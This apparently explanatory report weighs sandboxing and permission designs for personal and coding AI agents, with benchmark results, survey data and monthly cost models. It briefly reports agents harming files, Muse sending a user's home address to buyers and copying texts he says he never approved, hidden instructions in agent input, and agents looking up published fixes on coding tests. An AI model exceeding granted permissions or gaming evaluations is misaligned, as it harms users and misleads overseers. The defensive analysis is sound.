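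Users can't judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script.

A sandbox that removes hundreds of prompts like these gives up little protection. But people may also become less careful about actions that have effects outside the sandbox. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. That makes sense for a script that edits copies, but an email sent from a sandbox still reaches its recipient, just as it would from the designer's laptop.

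### How restrictions affect success

Few controlled studies have measured what agents lose under restrictions. The most detailed, *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done in a terminal, under three sets of rules. The loosest gave the agent administrator rights and an open network. The second removed only the administrator rights. The strictest also limited the agent to the 205 permitted domains mentioned earlier and let it write to only a few folders.

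Every agent did worse under the strictest rules, with success rates falling by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible, and average success on the other 82 fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. About 59% of the additional failures were runs that used up their time, and 37% were wrong solutions. Wrong solutions are worse for the designer, who will notice a session that never finishes but may not notice a wrong total.

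Successful runs with restrictions also took 13% more time, 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than successful runs on the same tasks without restrictions.

The rules reduced success mainly on tasks where they blocked the usual method. On 50 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest rules, and success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On another 32, the reference solution failed but the researchers found a different one that worked, and success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

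One of these 32 tasks resembles the designer's job. The agent has to process financial documents, and the reference solution installs software that recognises text in images. The strict rules blocked the normal installation, but the researchers got the same result by installing the software in the workspace. The designer already installs her tools before the session starts, so her agent shouldn't need this workaround.

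How much usefulness an agent loses also depends on the type of sandbox. Six of the seven impossible tasks required writing to a protected system folder, and the seventh required a blocked website. On the 82 solvable tasks, removing administrator rights alone lowered average success to 66.9%, which accounts for most of the total loss. An agent in a microVM can keep those rights, so it should lose less than these agents did, although the study didn't test that arrangement. Network limits might also have lowered success more if the researchers had tested them separately.

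The study is also limited to one benchmark, with three runs per task, and it measures how much the rules reduce the agents' usefulness but not how much safety they add. The agents received no warning about the restrictions and discovered them through error messages. The designer can tell her agent at the start that it has no web access, which may save it some pointless attempts.

*Permission Denied* reports that earlier studies each tested a single arrangement. The CaMeL system's success rate fell by several points and it used 2.8 times as many tokens, while Progent kept most of its agents' usefulness. Lower scores on coding tests in isolation can exaggerate the loss of ability, since Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that agents with internet access often looked up a published fix instead of working one out.

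Memory limits can hurt an agent even when it has every permission it needs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the success rate on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench was 6 percentage points higher with no memory or processor limits than with the tightest ones. On one task, some models began by installing a standard set of data tools and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. If the designer's sandbox stops for no clear reason, she should try giving it more memory before giving the agent more access.

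### Why many people don't use a sandbox

Benchmarks measure the extra work that isolation creates for the agent, but not for its owner. Prasakis surveyed 80 people before he built SideKernel. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) currently ran them in a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped doing so, and 35 (51.5%) had never done so.

Of the 33 current and former users, eight said they'd had to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch, eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties, but six of the seven former users said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

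Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, only four had looked into sandboxes and found them too difficult. Twenty-one had never considered one, 11 didn't know of a good option, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Seven said their coding agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient, so some of these "non-users" were probably using a sandbox.

Prasakis's survey was informal, and its percentages don't describe agent users in general. He recruited people through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and his university, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He expects actual sandbox use to be lower. The reasons people gave are more useful, because they suggest that many would need to hear about sandboxes before better design could help them.

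Prasakis then turned the three main complaints into 23 tests and applied them to five microVM products. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way to do what the test required, such as keeping installed software after a restart.

| Product | File sharing, of 9 | Networking, of 5 | Set-up, of 9 | Total, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
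| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis tested his own product, and based the tests on the complaints that had guided its design. He set the pass criteria beforehand and acknowledges the bias. His scoring didn't always favour him. His written definition of one file-sharing test rules out typing commands on the host, but he passed Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and SmolVM even though they used such commands.

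The totals also weight every feature equally, although some convenient features make a sandbox less safe. For example, SideKernel gets a point for automatically making services inside the sandbox available on the host, but Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use this to expose a harmful service. The designer doesn't need that feature. The set-up tests matter most to her, and both leading products passed eight of the nine.

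### Personal agents and connected accounts

A coding agent can do a lot with copied files, but a personal agent gets much of its value from access to its owner's accounts. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting Meta's Muse look through his inbox. Muse found an important message he had missed, drafted a reply, edited it with him and sent it. It couldn't have done any of this without access to the inbox.

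In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. They could still get some use out of a personal agent. In Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, the reviewer connected Muse to only two accounts from outside Meta, OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Spotify for music. Muse still set up price trackers, made a recipe book from videos she had saved on Instagram and built a page that tracked her published articles. Both reviewers reported impressions, and neither compared the same tasks with more and less access.

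Muse has also surprised its users in ways that a separate machine can't prevent. Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked Muse to help him sell things on Facebook Marketplace. It sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Robb first said Muse had done this without permission. After David Singleton of Meta got involved, Robb explained that Muse had prepared a message containing the pickup address and that he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He had expected Muse to check with him again before sharing the address.

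Meta's isolation worked as designed. Muse stayed inside its virtual machine and used a service Robb had connected, under a permission he had given. A permission prompt for one message to one named buyer would have protected him better than a stronger virtual machine. The designer could make the same mistake by choosing "allow always" for payment reminders.

Muse copied Jason Aten's text messages from his Mac, and the public accounts don't settle whether he agreed to this. According to Engadget, Singleton replied that users have to opt in to message syncing, implying that Aten had. Aten is certain that he never agreed, and adds that even if he had clicked something without realising what it did, a system shouldn't surprise people this way. In either case, Meta's virtual machine couldn't protect messages that came from Aten's own Mac.

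### Regaining usefulness at limited risk

The designer can recover much of what isolation takes away without giving the agent everything it could use. Each method costs her something.

With drafts, the agent does most of the work on a message, but the designer decides whether to send it. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?* describes a similar arrangement in OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages, which asks the user to approve each message and its recipients unless the user has granted lasting permission. The drawbacks are that nothing goes out while the designer is away and that the check is of little use if she stops reading the drafts.

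A user is more likely to keep reading approval requests if they give her something concrete to judge. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve risky actions such as destructive commands. Five finished emails, each with the client's name and the amount owed, should hold her attention better than fifty requests to run a script.

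Read-only access is a good way to start with a new account. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant it than other kinds of access. Limits on outbound traffic are still necessary because the agent can leak what it reads. A read-only agent also soon runs into work it can't finish. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack that a read-only token would have prevented, but the user's next task was to repair some code, which requires write access.

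A prepared machine image, a saved copy of a system with the right tools installed, spares users from setting everything up from scratch. One of Prasakis's respondents asked for such a "golden image", and SideKernel now has a command that saves installed software and settings for later sandboxes. The designer can install her spreadsheet tools once, save the image before any invoice enters the sandbox, and start from it every month. She still has to update the image now and then, and the agent will get stuck if it needs a tool she didn't think of.

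She can also widen the agent's access in stages:

1. The agent works only with copied invoices and a copied bank statement, and produces a table. She stays at this stage until the tables for two or three months match figures she has worked out herself.
2. The agent gets read-only access to the second mailbox, which contains only forwarded invoices. This saves her the monthly export.
3. In a separate session that receives only the checked table, the agent gets the drafts-only login for her accounting service.
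4. If she still wants more help, the agent prepares payment reminders in another session that contains only clients' names, addresses and overdue amounts. Software holds each reminder until she approves the text and the recipient.

Going slowly means the designer waits months for the full benefit and has to repeat the relevant isolation tests each time she adds something. A clean record at one stage is weak evidence about the next. Summer Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, and an agent that has never received a hidden instruction hasn't shown that it would ignore one. So before each stage, the designer should ask what she could lose if the agent went wrong, however well it has behaved so far.

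Permanent permissions can undo this gradual approach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of controlling an agent: approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and writing rules in advance. In their study of 113 people, Salerno and colleagues report that the advance rules blocked fewer actions that went too far than either of the other methods. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which delayed the decision until the agent was about to act, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

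The designer should therefore choose "allow once" for anything that sends a message or changes an account. She can keep "allow always" for actions she can easily undo, such as saving another draft.

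## What isolation costs in money and labour

The sandbox for the invoice-matching session costs the designer no money, because she already owns the laptop and Docker Sandboxes is free. It does take her time, as would any other arrangement. For someone who runs a single agent, the time is usually worth more than the computer.

### What to count

The designer should count only what isolation adds. She would pay for a model wherever the agent ran, so she leaves out model fees. That leaves these costs:

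- **Equipment or rent.** This is the price of a separate computer or the monthly charge for a rented one.
- **Electricity.** It matters only for a machine at home that is always on.
- **Storage for snapshots.** She needs an external drive, or space at the cloud provider.
- **Software licences.** Linux is free, but Windows often isn't. On Lightsail, Amazon's service for renting small virtual machines, plans start at $5 a month, or $9.50 with Windows, according to AWS's *Billing and account management*.
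- **Duplicate accounts.** A second mailbox is often free, but an accounting service may charge for a second user.
- **Labour.** She has to set up and test the isolation, install updates, check the records and occasionally rebuild. Copying invoices into a folder also counts if she does it only because of the sandbox.

### A formula for the monthly cost

Monthly cost = P ÷ M + R + H × V

P is the total price of her one-time purchases, and M is the number of months she expects to use them. R is the monthly running cost, including rent, electricity, storage, licences and extra accounts. H is the number of hours the isolation takes each month, and V is the value of each hour.

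She sets up the machine only once, so she divides the set-up hours by M and adds the result to H. She can treat rebuilding the same way, so if she expects a four-hour rebuild every two years, it adds ten minutes a month. V is what she would earn in an hour if she has enough clients to fill it, and otherwise what she would pay to have the hour free.

### Prices in late 2026

Apple (2026) advertises the Mac mini as a computer for always-on agents. The cheapest model costs $899 with 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage, according to PetaPixel's *Apple Announces Its Most Powerful Mac Mini Yet* (2026). The entry price was $599 in late 2024, according to BGR's *The Mac Mini Is Back With Powerful Next-Gen Performance* (2026). Comparisons that still use that price, such as SkyPilot's, understate the cost of a dedicated machine. Much of the increase comes from the AI boom, because data centres have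 pushed up the price of memory and storage chips (MacRumors, *Apple Hikes M4 Pro Mac Mini Starting Price Amid Rising Memory Costs*, 2026).

The cheapest Mac mini is enough for the designer, and she shouldn't pay for more internal storage just to hold snapshots. Tom's Hardware's *Apple price hikes continue* reports that moving to 1 TB adds $500, and an external drive is safer because she can unplug it.

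A rented machine with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory is enough for OpenClaw. VPSBenchmarks' *Basic Regular 4GB 2 cores by DigitalOcean* lists one for $24 a month or 3.57 cents an hour. SkyPilot puts the price at 3 to 5 cents an hour, and at less than $30 a month for a machine running day and night. The monthly figure holds only up to about 4 cents an hour, since a full month at 5 cents costs $36.50.

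Prices vary a lot between hosts. VPSLedger's *Hetzner 2026 price changes* (2026), checked on November 7, puts the full monthly cost with backups and a network address at $5.35 for a machine from OVHcloud and $26.84 for a new one from Hetzner. Prices also vary within one company, and webhosting.today (2026) lists Hetzner's cheapest cloud machine at €5.49 a month before extras.

Hosting prices also change quickly. heise's *Up to 200 percent* reports that Hetzner's price rise in June roughly doubled the average price of its cloud servers in Germany. Existing customers kept their old price unless they resized their machine, even to a smaller size. Maguire (2026), in *New VPS prices from 1 December*, announced that the host Leaseweb would change its prices for new orders on December 1. Anyone comparing hosts should check prices on the day they order and choose the right machine size at the start.

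Renting a machine only when needed can cost almost nothing. SkyPilot recommends stopping the machine between uses, but this saves money only if the provider stops charging for it. AWS charges for a stopped Lightsail machine until the customer deletes it. With a provider like that, the designer has to save a snapshot, delete the machine and create a new one from the snapshot next time.

Hosted agents have become cheaper. When Engadget compared Dots with Muse, individuals needed a $100-a-month plan to use Dots. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that the $20 Plus plan has included them since December 2. Muse has a free tier with a usage cap. TechRadar's *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business* reports that Muse's $20 plan allows 500 million tokens of text a week and its $100 plan allows 3 billion. These subscriptions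 also pay for the model, so the isolation costs less than the full price.

### The designer's options compared

The table below compares options for two jobs, the monthly matching session and daily watching for invoicing problems.

All the hours in the table and the value of $50 an hour are assumptions. Other assumptions are that she uses each arrangement for 36 months, buys a $70 external drive for the Mac mini and pays $2 a month to store a snapshot of a rented machine. The Mac mini draws an average of 10 watts, and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rental prices are DigitalOcean's, and the occasional rental runs for four hours a month. The table excludes taxes and any charges for duplicate accounts.

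| Option | Job | Money per month | Set-up hours, once | Upkeep hours per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine on her laptop | Monthly matching | $0 | 3 | 0.5 | $29 |
| Rented machine, only when needed | Monthly matching | $2 | 6 | 1 | $60 |
| Muse, free tier | Daily watching | $0 | 2 | 0.5 | $28 |
| Dots, on the Plus plan | Daily watching | $20 | 2 | 0.5 | $48 |
| Rented machine, always on | Daily watching | $26 | 6 | 2 | $134 |
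| Mac mini | Daily watching | $28 | 6 | 2 | $137 |

The purchases for the Mac mini come to $969, or about $27 a month over 36 months, and electricity adds about $1.50 a month. The six hours of set-up are worth $300, or about $8 a month over the same period, and the two hours of monthly upkeep are worth $100. Labour therefore makes up about four-fifths of the monthly total.

The laptop is the better choice for monthly matching because renting a machine costs more and takes more time. For daily watching, hosted agents are much cheaper than either machine she would run herself, mainly because the vendor does the maintenance. The formula doesn't include how much each option exposes or who controls it, and she may still prefer her own machine for those reasons.

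#### Which assumption changes the ranking

Upkeep time affects the cost most. The Mac mini would cost less than Dots only if she spent under about 13 minutes a month maintaining it. She could manage that by skipping updates and never checking the records, but the machine would then be unsafe. Home servers often look cheap because their owners skip this work.

With a cheaper host such as OVHcloud, at $5.35 a month, an always-on machine would cost her less than Dots if its upkeep took under about 40 minutes. That may be realistic for someone who already manages servers.

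The other assumptions change less:

- The Mac mini becomes cheaper than the always-on DigitalOcean machine if she keeps it for more than about 40 months.
- Using her old laptop instead of a new Mac mini saves $25 a month, which still leaves a total of about $112.
- If she already pays for ChatGPT Plus, Dots add nothing to her bill, and their total falls to $28.
- If she reaches the Plus plan's usage limits and moves to the $100 plan, the total for Dots rises to $128, close to the cost of a rented machine. But she would then be paying for a lot of model use too, which the table leaves out for the machines she runs herself.

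Ready-made machines reduce set-up time. Amazon offers a Lightsail machine with OpenClaw already installed, and the AWS blogger who introduced it found installing OpenClaw at home "not easy". If the Lightsail machine saved her three hours, the saving would be only about $4 a month when spread over three years. She would still have to install updates and check the records, and those tasks account for most of the cost.

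She should also compare the cost with what the agent saves her. If the agent's daily watching saves her two hours a month, worth $100, running the agent on a new Mac mini costs more than doing the work herself. Dots would leave her about $50 ahead.

### Running many agents

Suppose a company gives each of its 100 employees an agent. If every agent has its own always-on machine at $24 a month, the company pays $2,400 a month, mostly for idle machines. If each agent works only 40 hours a month, renting the same machines by the hour would cost $143. To avoid making employees wait for a machine to start, the company could keep ten spares running for another $240. The total would still be less than $400, plus storage for whatever the agents need to keep between sessions.

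Memory per sandbox matters much more to this company than to the designer. VPSLedger's comparison of 35 rental plans found a median price of $5.59 a month per gigabyte of memory. At that price, 100 sandboxes with 4 GB each cost about $2,240 a month if they all run at once, and 100 with 0.5 GB each cost about $280. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found defaults ranging from about 0.5 to 19 GB, and 100 sandboxes with 19 GB each would cost more than $10,000 a month. The company should measure how much memory its agents use before accepting a product's default.

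#### Tencent's sandboxes

The Chinese technology company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents on programming tasks. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) describe why their company chose gVisor and how much work it took to make programs run properly inside it.

One reason was cost. They write that gVisor is significantly cheaper because it also works inside ordinary rented virtual machines, while microVMs have to run directly on physical servers. They give no prices, and some cloud providers do allow one virtual machine to run inside another, so the difference depends on the provider. Hetzner lists a physical server at $217.10 a month plus a $109 set-up fee, a reasonable price when dozens of sandboxes share the server, but not for one agent.

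The drawback was compatibility. When Tencent's engineers ran 74,379 test cases in both ordinary containers and gVisor, 86.78% passed in containers and 85.18% in gVisor. If the same gap held across a million sandboxes a day, 16,000 more would fail each day. The designer, with one session a month, would probably never notice the difference.

Coding agents sorted through thousands of cases in which the results differed, and the engineers closely reviewed more than 100 of them. Many failures had the same few causes, so a single fix could repair hundreds of cases. The fixes raised gVisor's pass rate to 86.91%, and Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to it loses almost no correctness. This is true on average, but two of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 that passed in ordinary containers still failed in gVisor.

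One flaw also wasted computing power by causing a common terminal program to keep a processor core 96.6% busy in every agent's sandbox while doing nothing useful, compared with almost 0% in an ordinary container. In 100 sandboxes, this would occupy nearly 97 cores. At roughly $12 a core per month, based on DigitalOcean's price, the company would waste about $1,160 a month without any agent failing.

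Tencent published this account on gVisor's own blog, which is unlikely to carry a discouraging report. The account describes the kind of work a large operator has to do but gives no figures for staff hours or money.

#### Shared images, central logs and staff

Few companies run millions of sandboxes. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a more typical problem. Employees of UiPath, which makes office automation software, wanted to use OpenClaw, and some may have installed it without asking. The security team built a virtual machine that anyone could start with one command. It runs OpenClaw under a restricted account, with add-ons and most messaging channels switched off.

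A shared set-up like this spreads the labour across many agents. Suppose a specialist spends 40 hours a month on it at $100 an hour. That costs $4,000 a month, or $40 per agent for 100 agents and $800 per agent for five. If employees ran their own machines, two hours of upkeep a month at $50 an hour would cost $100 per agent. With these assumed figures, the shared set-up is cheaper above 40 agents.

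UiPath's version builds the virtual machine separately on each user's computer. The team would like to prepare finished images instead, for use both locally and in the cloud. These should start sooner and make the machines more alike, but they also copy any mistake in the image to every agent.

Each machine continuously sends its logs to central storage, and its permission to do so expires after at most seven days. Shortly before then, the software blocks access to the agent until the user runs a command to renew the permission. If this takes two minutes a week, 100 employees together spend about 14 hours a month on it, which a company would miss if it counted only its security staff's time.

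UiPath also waits a few days before offering a new version of OpenClaw, so that others have time to discover a compromised release. The same policy would have kept out the altered version of Cline, which was available for eight hours. Waiting takes almost no labour, but it leaves known flaws unrepaired for longer, so staff need a way to install an urgent fix at once.

Hosted agents would spare the company much of this work. Mediasat reports that Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers and cost nothing extra through January 13, 2027. A company budgeting beyond that date may have to pay for them.

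### A test of whether isolation pays

Isolation pays for itself if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs:

(p − q) × L > C + W

Here p is the chance of a serious loss in a year without isolation, q is the chance with isolation, and L is the size of the loss. C is the yearly cost of isolation, and W is the value of the work that isolation prevents the agent from doing.

For the matching sandbox on the designer's laptop, C is about $350 a year. Suppose the restrictions also add 15 minutes of work a month for her, such as finding missing invoices herself. W is then $150 a year, so isolation has to prevent at least $500 of loss a year on average.

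Now suppose that a serious incident would cost her $8,000 in lost work and compensation to a client. She guesses that the chance is 10% a year if the agent runs directly on her laptop and 2% if it runs in the sandbox. The sandbox then prevents an average loss of 8% of $8,000, or $640 a year, which is $140 more than it costs.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If the chances are 5% and 1%, the sandbox prevents only $320 of loss and doesn't pay for itself. Nobody has published reliable figures for either chance. News reports cover agents that did damage, but not how many ran for a year without trouble.

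She should also count only losses that the isolation can prevent. A sandbox could stop an agent from deleting her design files, but not from putting a wrong total in the table. If she counts both, she will overestimate the sandbox's value.

#### Why rare, very large losses make the result uncertain

Suppose there is also a small chance that the agent leaks a client's unreleased product designs from her laptop, and that she would owe the client $500,000 if it did. The sandbox doesn't contain those designs, and she guesses that it would prevent four out of five such losses. The table shows how much this adds to the benefit if the smaller incidents account for only $320 a year.

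| Chance of the large loss per year, without isolation | Average large loss prevented per year | Total prevented per year | Does the sandbox pay for its $500 cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $40 | $360 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $400 | $720 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $4,000 | $4,320 | Yes, more than eight times over |

The answer now depends almost entirely on the yearly chance of a large loss, which she can't estimate from her own experience. Even if it were 1 in 100, she would probably work for decades without such a loss. Other people's records also leave the chance uncertain. If 1,000 people each ran a similar agent for a year and none had a large loss, the true chance could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, because about 5% of such groups would have no losses at that rate. At 3 in 1,000, the sandbox would prevent an average of $1,200 of large losses a year.

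The average also doesn't show what the loss would do to her. A $500,000 loss that a big company can absorb could put a self-employed designer out of business. It can therefore make sense for her to spend more on isolation than the average loss it prevents, for the same reason people buy insurance.

Even a company with many agents can't rely on average losses if all its agents use the same image, because one compromised update could affect them all on the same day. Its losses would then come all at once rather than spread over many years.

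The designer can still reduce the largest possible loss by keeping clients' unreleased work away from the agent. Each client whose work she keeps away is one fewer who might claim compensation, and for the matching job this takes almost no money or labour.
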